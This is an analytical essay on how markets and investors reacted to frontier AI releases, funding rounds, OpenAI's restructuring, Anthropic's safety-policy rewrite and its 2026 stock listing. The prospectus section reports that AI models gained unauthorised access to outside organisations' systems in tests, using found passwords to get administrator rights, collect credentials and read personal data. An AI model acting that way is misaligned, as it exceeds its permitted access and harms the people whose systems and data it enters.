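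The most exposed companies earned 0.604% a week more than the least exposed over the whole period. When Borri and colleagues left out every week with a release from a leading developer, the difference was still 0.343%. Much of the advantage therefore built up outside release weeks, perhaps as investors saw how much customers were using the models. Exposure to the use of closed models brought a statistically significant advantage of 0.516% a week, while the 0.230% advantage from exposure to the use of open models was not significant.

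### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

The Chinese models DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 both came close to the best American models when they were released, but different companies' shares fell after each release. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026), by an economist at Italy's central bank, compares the two cases.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science, while o1-preview cost about 27 times as much per unit of text. DeepSeek also reported very low training costs. By one account, the base model cost about $5.6 million and the later reinforcement learning $294,000, excluding earlier research and experiments. Outside estimates for comparable American models ranged from $79 million to $192 million. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 at 50–60% of the listed prices of OpenAI's GPT-5.6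 Sol, but Kimi K3 used more text than most models to reach an answer. Running a full set of benchmark tests cost 29% less with Kimi K3 than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Share or index | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
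| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | – | −35.1% |

The broad indexes fell by nearly the same amount after R1 and Kimi K3, but Nvidia lost far more after R1. With a beta of 2, its abnormal return was −14.0% after R1 and −1.6% after Kimi K3. Taboga's explanation is that R1 made investors doubt how many chips AI would need, whereas Kimi K3 was one more good model at roughly the existing price. Rival Chinese laboratories such as Zhipu AI and MiniMax, which mainly sell models, had the most to fear from another supplier. Alibaba and the phone maker Xiaomi also develop models, but they have other businesses, and Xiaomi's shares rose 3.9%.

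Both models were near the frontier, so capability alone cannot explain this pattern. The expected effect on each company's profits explains it much better. However, other events may also have moved prices. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were already revaluing chip shares while the conflict between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Taboga presents the figures as descriptive and does not try to isolate the models' effect. He also chose the windows after reading market commentary on when prices had moved, which makes them more likely to contain large movements.

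Investors could read DeepSeek's benchmark scores for R1 on 20 January, but prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after outsiders had analysed the model and figures on its adoption had circulated. This delay suggests that investors gave more weight to checks by others than to the developer's own announcement. However, they could not fully check the low training costs, because the figures came mostly from DeepSeek itself, and analysts later questioned them.

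Demand for AI chips did not decline over the next eighteen months, despite fears that it would collapse. People used many more open and Chinese models during that time, but their use of closed models grew too. Cheaper AI seems to have led customers to use more of it. Investors may have correctly judged that R1 was good and cheap but misjudged what this meant for Nvidia's profits.

### Software companies and AI agents

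In early 2026, shares in software companies fell after AI developers introduced new agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The agents promised revenue for their developers but threatened the revenue of software companies, because an agent that can draft contracts or update customer records might replace specialised software or allow a customer to pay for fewer users.

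A software company's share price can fall a long way before the company loses any customers. Suppose investors require a return (r) of 10% and expect the company's yearly cash flow (C) to grow by 5% a year (g). The company is then worth C / (r − g), or 20 times its yearly cash flow. If a new AI agent leads investors to expect growth of only 3%, the company is worth about 14.3 times its cash flow, a fall of 29%. Investors therefore have to guess at sales many years away, and a convincing demonstration can change that guess as much as a year of accounts.

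The rise in software shares after Amodei's call for a slowdown in September is consistent with fear of competition from AI agents, but neither episode establishes how much of the earlier fall the agents caused. Researchers tend to notice product launches that are followed by price drops and forget those that aren't, so a fair test would begin with a full list of launches. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) includes event studies of announcements about what agents can do, and argues that these announcements lead investors to revalue some companies more than others. Gong calls this part of the work exploratory and uses it mainly to illustrate a wider theory about automated trading and investment.

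### Anthropic's shares and the encryption rumour

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, which made it possible to track the share price of a company whose revenue depends on new models. Less than two weeks later, the shares jumped on a rumour about one of its research results.

On the weekend of 28 and 29 November, people speculated that an AI laboratory had broken RSA-2048, an encryption method that protects much of the internet. A cryptic post by an Anthropic security engineer had fed the rumours, according to *Anthropic-Aktie im Aufwind* (2026), a German report published before the US market opened on Monday. That day, Reuters reported that Anthropic was planning an announcement about post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic's shares closed at $106.45, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest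 price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

Anthropic shares rose 15.86% on a day when the S&P 500 gained 0.64%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Even with a beta of 2, the abnormal return would be about 14.6%. About a third of the rise came before the market opened.

Anthropic published its papers on Monday evening, after the market had closed, and they were much less alarming than the rumour. Unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer and only slightly weakened the mathematics behind two encryption standards, according to Otto (2026) in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. If investors had bought the shares because they believed Anthropic could break today's encryption, the price should have dropped on Tuesday, but it held up that morning, as Tangermann (2026)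 reported in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets*. By Thursday the shares had reached a record $123.18 in trading, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

Investors may have cared less about encryption than about the model that did the research. A company that can produce new results in cryptography probably has a strong product on the way, and the published papers supported that inference even though they disproved the rumour. In an earlier article, *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, Tangermann (2026) offers the less flattering explanation that publicity alone was enough to lift the shares.

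The research may also have had little to do with Monday's 16% move. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, during a wider fall in technology shares, then recovered by 10.98% on the Friday. After a gain that large, a 16% move on the next trading day may not have been very unusual. The shares had traded for only six days before that Monday, too few to estimate their beta or normal daily movement.

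On the same Monday, Amodei proposed federal rules that would require testing and audits and limit how fast companies can develop the most advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO's Federal AI Proposal* (2026). Some investors may have expected these rules to reduce Anthropic's sales, and others may have expected them to hold back its rivals. Technology shares also recovered that day and there were rumours of a breakthrough, so an effect of one or two per cent from the proposal, in either direction, would have been undetectable.

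## Private funding rounds and company structures

The conditions in a private company's contracts with investors are good evidence of what those investors want, because the company loses money if it fails to meet them. OpenAI's contracts are especially informative because the company started with a structure meant to put its mission ahead of profit, and investors later made billions of dollars conditional on changing part of it.

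### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit in 2015. In March 2019 it created a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019), which could take outside investment but limited each investor's return. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would keep anything above that. In TechCrunch's example, a $10 million investment reaches the cap once it returns $1 billion. If the same investment would otherwise have returned $3 billion, the nonprofit receives the other $2 billion.

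A cap of this kind matters only if the company is extraordinarily successful, but such outcomes can account for most of a venture investment's expected value. Suppose an investor sees a 90% chance of getting nothing back, a 9% chance of 20 times the investment and a 1% chance of 1,000 times. Without a cap, the expected return is 1.8 + 10 = 11.8 times the investment. With a cap of 100 times, it is 1.8 + 1 = 2.8 times. With a cap of 6 times, it is 0.6 times, so the investor should expect to lose money.

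Investors have reason to accept low profit caps only once failure has become less likely. OpenAI's caps fell at first. The company negotiated them separately with each later investor, and Altman said the cap was in "single digits" by 2021, according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. But The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling in about four years.

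The first investors also accepted very weak rights. In a purple box at the top of their paperwork, OpenAI warned that its duty to its charter came before their returns, even if they lost their whole stake. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and only directors without a financial stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also said it might merge with another developer to avoid a race, leaving investors with nothing. Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, invested on these terms. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, after the first round, and became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling its technology, according to Fortune (2019).

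### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board did not cite a specific safety dispute. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI by then but had no seat on the board, and it learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

Microsoft's shares closed 1.7% lower that day while the S&P 500 rose 0.1%. Assuming a beta of 1, the abnormal return was −1.8%, or about $50 billion for a company then worth $2.8 trillion. That loss was larger than the value of Microsoft's whole interest in OpenAI. Investors were about to value OpenAI at $86 billion, and Microsoft was reportedly entitled to at most 49% of its profits, a share worth about $42 billion at that valuation. Shareholders may have feared for the Microsoft products that relied on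 OpenAI's models, but a fall of 1.8% is also within the range of ordinary daily movements. On Monday, after Microsoft offered Altman a job, its shares rose 2.1%, 1.3 percentage points more than the market.

OpenAI's employees had more influence than its shareholders after the board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many also had money at stake, because the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at an $86 billion valuation, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors left. The share sale went ahead early in 2024.

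OpenAI told investors in 2019 that its board could override their interests, and the board later did so without consulting them. The board could not make its decision last, because the staff could leave and a rich partner was ready to hire them. An assessment of a structure like this should therefore cover both what the board is allowed to do and what happens to the company after it acts.

### Money tied to a new structure

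In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. It told investors that it would become a more traditional for-profit company within two years, according to CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University. If it did not, investors could ask for their money back, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024). The Peak, citing the New York Times, reports instead that the investment would turn into debt. Either way, investors would not have to keep holding shares in a company with the old structure.

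The terms of the next round are clearer because SoftBank published them in its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). In March 2025 it agreed to invest up to $40 billion, of which it planned to pass up to $10 billion to other investors. The second of two payments would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025, or early 2026 in some circumstances, and only $10 billion otherwise. The first payment, of $10 billion, did not have this condition. Half of the total, $20 billion, therefore depended on the recapitalization, compared with the loss of about $5 billion that OpenAI had expected for 2024.

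An economic waterfall is the order in which a company divides its profits among those with a claim on them. SoftBank's published condition therefore concerned the caps and the nonprofit's claim on the excess. It did not mention control of the board or any safety policy.

OpenAI had planned to end its nonprofit's control of the company, but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. On 28 October 2025 its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Investors and employees received ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and kept the right to appoint its directors. Microsoft held about 27%. The attorneys general also obtained a commitment that directors would consider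 only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security.

SoftBank still completed its remaining $22.5 billion investment on 26 December, and co-investors put in $11 billion instead of the planned $10 billion, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). Investors had thus insisted on removing the limit on their profits but tolerated a nonprofit that could still overrule them. After November 2023, they may have doubted that the nonprofit would use this power often. They may also have thought the power would help or harm them too little to be worth bargaining over.

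OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion in March 2026, but found it harder to raise money in the autumn. In September, investors offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). OpenAI then sought at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, and settled for up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. It had received about $11 billion by 6 November and had to extend the round in December, according to the Financial Times, as cited in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026).

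金融界's *消息称OpenAI完成110亿美元首期新融资 估值1.25万亿美元* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, attributes the smaller size of the round to the fall in listed AI shares. Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) says those shares dropped in October after a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was much lower than believed. The round also followed several pieces of bad safety news, including the agents' attack on outside computer systems that had alarmed Amodei, but no published term of the deal refers to safety.

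### Anthropic's structure and the pause pledge

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start and never capped its investors' profits. The main protection for its mission is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can eventually elect a majority of the board. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement, so Anthropic's investors gave up less than OpenAI's first investors did. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggests that the public benefit form could lead some investors to discount the shares. Any such discount was too small to stop Anthropic from raising more in each private round.

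The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, included a pledge to pause but did not deter large investors. Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion six days later, and Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion the following month. Amazon had probably settled most of its terms before the policy came out, but it is unlikely to have been surprised by it.

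The February 2026 rewrite, version 3.0, is a better test because it dropped the pledge to pause, which investors might have cared about. GovAI lists other ways in which it weakened the policy:

- Security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model's weights became a recommendation for the whole industry.
- Anthropic no longer promises a full written case that it has made risks acceptable once a model can automate the work of a junior AI researcher.
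- It specifies safeguards for the next level of capability only, where it had previously outlined two.

With its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, and narrowed its promise to delay. Under the policy, the company will hold back a "highly capable" model if it has a clear lead over all competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also hold back such a model if every competitor that has one has strong safety measures that Anthropic does not yet match.

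Both promises are easier to keep than the old one, because a company with a clear lead can wait without falling behind, and one whose competitors are all careful loses less by being careful too. By Spence's reasoning, a promise that is easier to keep is also easier for a careless company to copy, so investors who had paid a premium for the pledge should have paid less after February.

However, the old pledge was less firm than it looked, because from October 2024 a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. GovAI's researchers had already thought the company unlikely to pause. Others took the promise more seriously, and Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments. In April, Anthropic clarified in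 its change log that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, as any company is.

### Did investors penalise the change?

Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation on 12 February 2026, twelve days before its rewritten safety framework, version 3.0, took effect. It raised another $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation on 28 May. Excluding that $65 billion, its valuation had risen from $380 billion to $900 billion in fifteen weeks.

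Revenue grew even faster, from $14 billion a year to more than $47 billion, so investors paid less for each dollar of it. In principle this could be a penalty for the weaker policy. The earlier rounds suggest otherwise:

| Anthropic round | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $183 billion | over $5 billion | below 37 |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
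| May 2026 | $965 billion | over $47 billion | below 21 |

The ratio fell by about a quarter between September and February, while the pledge was still in force, and by about a quarter again after Anthropic dropped it. Investors usually pay less per dollar of revenue as a company gets bigger, because they expect its growth to slow.

The rewrite could still have reduced Anthropic's valuation modestly. A 5% loss, or about $50 billion, would not be visible in a valuation that had more than doubled. Investors could also have asked for better protection instead of a lower price, and the company did not publish the full terms. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had also refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models and forfeited the contract, as the Future of Life Institute recounts. That refusal gave investors who cared about the company's principles a reason to pay more, which could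 have offset any discount for the rewrite.

The lead investors' statements give little sign that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy mattered to them. Anthropic (2026) published comments from four of them with the May round, and none mentioned the policy. Altimeter Capital pointed to adoption by demanding organisations, Dragoneer to "breathtaking" technological progress, and Sequoia Capital to the complex work businesses give Claude. Only Greenoaks mentioned the mission, which it saw as reinforcing the company's culture and commercial momentum. Anthropic chose which comments to publish, but because it advertises its concern for safety, it would have had good reason to include one about the policy.

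### Companies funded before they had a product

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) raised billions of dollars without any sales, so its investors cannot have been paying for revenue growth. It was founded in June 2024 by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Sam Altman, and two colleagues. They said that their business model would insulate safety from short-term commercial pressure. In September 2024, when it had about ten employees, SSI raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion. It raised another $2 billion at $32 billion in April 2025, having released nothing between the two rounds.

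Daniel Gross, one of SSI's founders, told Reuters that the company wanted investors who supported its mission and would let it spend a couple of years on research before selling anything. Those investors may have been paying for safety, but they had no published thresholds or safeguards to judge, since SSI was not among the twelve companies whose frameworks METR compared in December 2025. They could, however, judge Sutskever's record, which includes some of the most influential research in modern AI.

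Unlike Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, did not put safety in its name or make it its sole purpose. It raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in July 2025, also before it had a product. A famous researcher leaving a leading laboratory was evidently enough to raise billions. The two companies' founders differ in so many other ways that comparing them cannot show whether SSI's promise of safety added to its valuation.

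Investors who cared about safety seem to have mattered to Anthropic in its early years. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds research on the dangers of AI, led its first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and also funded work on AI risk, led a $580 million round in 2022. Both rounds came before Anthropic released Claude to the public in 2023, and their total is about 1% of what the company raised in May 2026. Investors with an unusual concern for safety may be able to fund a new laboratory, but there are too few of them to pay for its data centres.

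### What valuations move with

The next table compares the main laboratories at two dates. Performance is METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. The framework scores come from Stelling and colleagues. Google DeepMind has no valuation or revenue of its own because it belongs to Alphabet.

| Laboratory | Time horizon, summer 2025 | Framework score | Valuation and annualised revenue, around late 2025 | Valuation and annualised revenue, spring 2026 |
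|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 h 17 min | 33% | $500 billion (October), $12 billion (July) | $852 billion, $24 billion (March) |
| Anthropic | 1 h 45 min | 34% | $183 billion (September), over $5 billion (August) | $965 billion, over $47 billion (May) |
| xAI | 1 h 50 min | 16% | about $230 billion (January 2026), $0.4 billion (July–September) | part of SpaceX |
| Google DeepMind | 39 min | 20% | – | – |

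Framework scores do not correspond to valuations. xAI had half of Anthropic's score and less than a tenth of its revenue, but investors valued it more highly, though its valuation came four months later in a rising market. Anthropic also overtook OpenAI's valuation without improving its framework. Between the two dates, Anthropic weakened its policy and its valuation rose more than fivefold, while OpenAI's rose by 70%. Revenue grew about ninefold at Anthropic and twofold at OpenAI.

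Capability and valuation appear to be more closely related. The three laboratories with valuations rank in the same order by time horizon as by late-2025 valuation. But with only three companies, two unrelated rankings would match one time in six. The five-minute gap between xAI and Anthropic is also much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimates.

Even a larger table would not separate the causes. A better model brings in customers, their payments attract investors, and the money buys chips to train the next model. It also pays for safety researchers, who write longer frameworks. A laboratory could therefore have both a high valuation and a good framework even if no investor or customer had read the framework. Changes within one company are somewhat more informative. Deutscher reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said growth was slow in the first half of 2026 and picked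 up after the June release of GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Brockman also credited the company's coding tools and a productivity application.

### What the valuations assume

Economists can also work backwards from a valuation to the future it would require. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, did this for OpenAI's March round and Anthropic's May round. In its basic form, the calculation sets the valuation P equal to the cash the company would produce in ten years of growth, plus everything after that:

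P = Σ R_t·m_t / (1 + r)^t + R₁₀·m₁₀·(1 + g) / ((r − g)(1 + r)^10)

The sum runs from year 1 to year 10. R_t is revenue in year t, m_t is the share of it left as cash after all costs and investment, r is the yearly return investors require, and g is growth after year 10. In Peterson's main case, r is 15%, g is 2%, and m rises steadily from −10% to 25%. OpenAI would need yearly revenue of $1.32 trillion by year 10, 55 times its level in March 2026, and Anthropic would need $1.47 trillion. If investors require a 10% return and the companies keep 40% of revenue as cash, the figures fall to $347 billion and $386 billion.

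In the main case, about three-quarters of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation comes from cash produced after year ten. The company produces $330 billion of cash in year ten, and the cash from all later years is worth $330 billion × 1.02 / 0.13, or about $2.6 trillion, at that point. That is equivalent to about $640 billion today.

Peterson does not consider safety, but adding a 1% yearly chance that an accident or a government order ends OpenAI's business would lower the company's value in the main case by about 15%, or $127 billion. Safeguards that halved the risk would be worth about $60 billion to shareholders, far more than any developer is known to spend on them. Investors who never ask for such safeguards must think the risk is much smaller, doubt that a framework reduces it, or expect to sell their shares before it matters.

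The headline valuations are also uncertain. Investors in these rounds usually buy preferred shares, which pay out before ordinary shares if the company does badly, so multiplying their price by the total number of shares overstates what the company is worth. Cloud companies that invest may also agree to a high share price to win the developer's business. The two companies may count sales made through cloud providers differently, which would make their revenues hard to compare.

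Peterson also asks whether investors could be paying for something other than access to models. OpenAI has proposed licensing its technology and charging for results in scientific work, and either company could earn royalties on drugs that its models help to discover. The public documents do not contain enough information to value these plans or to show that investors counted on them. If investors did count on them, capability claims would matter even more to valuations, since a model that can discover drugs is worth more than one that only earns subscription revenue.

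The money also brings obligations that make caution more expensive. Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to infrastructure over about a decade and must pay roughly 80% of that whether or not it uses the capacity, according to a Reuters report cited by Peterson. The payments it cannot avoid average about $41 billion a year, close to its annualised revenue in May 2026. OpenAI had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres by July, according to The Information, cited by Deutscher. A developer that delayed its next model for six months would still have to pay these bills while its customers considered competitors' releases.

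## Anthropic's stock market listing in 2026

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its listing on 26 October 2026, giving buyers more than three weeks to read it before trading began on 19 November. In the document, which was about 300 pages long, the company described how its own products might cause a catastrophe. All buyers at the listing had this same document, whereas investors in earlier funding rounds had negotiated in private.

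### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic writes that people inside and outside the company fear that advanced AI without appropriate safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). This cautious wording reports other people's concerns instead of giving the company's own estimate. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company downplays both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal business.

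Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. The company also warns that its models increasingly do its safety research, that its ability to measure their alignment may decline, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

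The risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. Its length is weak evidence of candour, because a company loses little by including warnings, and they help protect it if investors later sue. Amodei had also publicly warned of existential risk for years. The account of the four models gave investors better evidence, since it describes events that outsiders could check.

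*Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) objects that Anthropic counts harms only as possible costs to itself. The filing mentions people's overreliance on AI once and does not mention the loss of skills that can follow. The standard of financial materiality requires this focus on the company, and the filings that Allmendinger and colleagues studied had the same gap. Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, publish a second document on the harms its products cause to everyone else.

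Anthropic gives investors commercial reasons both for and against caution. Its safety positioning may attract business customers, but its precautions may slow improvements to its models. According to Mills, the company also acknowledges that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and that their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

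### Who controls the company

The cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describe five classes of shares:

| Class | Holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
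| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Even if all public shareholders vote together, they cannot outvote the founders on general matters. Shareholder voting, the strategy Broccardo and colleagues favoured, therefore cannot make Anthropic more or less careful against its founders' wishes. The founders' majority also protects against a bidder who might buy the company and drop its safety policy.

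The Trust can elect most of the board, although one of those seats needs additional approval. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that it will run the company only once enough founders have left. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

Outside shareholders have little power to enforce the trust agreement. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that an investor or group can sue to enforce it only after holding at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year. If 10 billion shares counted, that stake would cost $83 billion at the offer price. If more than 11.3 billion counted, all the buyers in the public offering together would hold too few shares to sue.

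Management makes most day-to-day decisions about risk. A specialist team tests each model before release for capabilities that could help cyberattackers, and the company then decides case by case whether to delay it, restrict access or withhold it. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate. A Risk Report needs approval from both the board and the Trust only if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risks other developers already create. Sharma asks what would happen if management, the board and the Trust disagreed while a delay was costing the company money.

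Analysts had treated these arrangements as a possible weakness before the filing. PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 but expected the prospectus to move it to between 5.5 and 8.5, depending partly on whether the founders had control and whether the Trust kept its status.

### Why the half-year loss was so large

Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $16.3 billion, according to press reports collected by AiSeek. About $72 billion of the loss came from revaluing convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares.

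Suppose a company borrows 100 through a note that converts into shares currently worth 100. If the share price doubles, the company owes the lender shares worth 200, and it may have to record the extra 100 as a loss even though it has paid nothing. Anthropic's loss was large mainly because investors valued the company more highly than before.

Anthropic's operating loss, which excludes such revaluations, was about $690 million, or less than 1% of the total loss. Mowshowitz adds that the business took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent over the half-year. An investor would have been wrong to attribute the headline loss to Anthropic's caution or to see it as a sign that the company was running out of money.

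### The offer and the first two weeks of trading

Anthropic first proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. On 18 November it priced 980 million shares at $83, for a total of $81.3 billion, which suggests strong demand (Anthropic, 2026). The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the total to $93.5 billion, according to the company's closing announcement (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this, and existing shareholders who sold shares received the rest.

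Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, separately bought $26.0 billion of Class N shares at the same price. These shares carry no votes, but votes would have given the companies little influence because Anthropic's founders control it. Most of them also sell chips or computing power, so they had reasons to support Anthropic beyond the return on its shares.

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and fell to about $97 within half an hour, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). They closed at $97.17, 13% below the opening price. The wider market also fell that day. The Nasdaq Composite lost 2.3% and US indexes reached seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

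News outlets gave very different valuations of Anthropic because they counted different numbers of shares. *Anthropic’s lower-than-expected IPO valuation* (Forlini, 2026) equates a share price of $70–78 with a valuation of $1.26–1.41 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares. Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed $1.27 trillion at a price of $96, which implies 13.2 billion. The same page listed 7.58 billion shares outstanding, which would make the company worth $728 billion at that price. The smaller counts probably leave out some share classes, or shares that Anthropic will issue when notes convert and employees receive stock.

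| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value with 18 billion shares | Value with 13.2 billion shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer | $83.00 | $1.49 trillion | $1.10 trillion |
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | $2.01 trillion | $1.47 trillion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.75 trillion | $1.28 trillion |
| Week of 23 November, low | $73.85 | $1.33 trillion | $0.97 trillion |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $1.92 trillion | $1.41 trillion |
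| 2 December, close | $111.78 | $2.01 trillion | $1.48 trillion |
| 3 December, close | $119.68 | $2.15 trillion | $1.58 trillion |

The larger share count is better for comparison with the offer valuations in the press. Using it, the offer price valued Anthropic at about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. The ratio in the May funding round was just under 21, so investors were not paying noticeably less for each dollar of revenue after reading the prospectus.

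### Why the offer fell short of $2 trillion

Wealth Professional's *Anthropic chases a record US$2 trillion debut on Wall Street* cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's bankers had told potential investors the listing could value the company at about $2 trillion. The offer price valued it at about a quarter less. The bankers were trying to sell the shares, and no investor had paid the higher price, so part of the gap may reflect the bankers' optimism.

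Slower growth plausibly explains some of the rest. Revenue grew 144% from the first quarter to the second, but only 47% from the second to the third. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI over the summer because customers disliked some of its models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Yet the estimate of Anthropic's value on prediction markets fell by only about 4% when the third-quarter revenue came out. Mowshowitz explains that traders already knew about the difficulties, so the total effect was probably larger.

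Anthropic's creditworthiness was another worry. Estimates of its spending commitments, mostly for computing, range from $750 billion to about $900 billion, and missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. The company had $131 billion on hand before the listing, by Mowshowitz's count, and the sale added about $118 billion before fees. It expected to spend about $70 billion on these commitments in the coming year. A near-term default therefore looked remote, although revenue would have to keep growing to cover the later payments.

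Aman Verjee of Practical Venture Capital told Forlini that computing costs and slower growth had made buyers hesitate, and that political opposition to data centres had hurt the wider market. Anthropic also had a dispute with the Pentagon. The controversy over Nvidia's chips and China is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's share price in particular, because the shares rose 7.1% on 3 December, when EconoTimes reported that a US senator had accused Nvidia's chief executive of lying about the risk of chips reaching China's military.

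Two other investors told Forlini that the low price was deliberate. Lior Prosor of Deep33 called it a smart strategy that gave nervous investors room for a gain, and Darian Shirazi of Gradient thought Anthropic wanted good publicity from a rising share price. Selling all the shares in the offering at the first day's closing price would have raised about $16 billion more.

The September call for a slowdown could also have lowered growth expectations. However, Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's prospectus presented slower development as something the whole industry would have to do together. The only step Anthropic offered to take alone was admitting outside evaluators. Investors who believed this had little reason to expect that Anthropic's own caution would make it fall behind its rivals.

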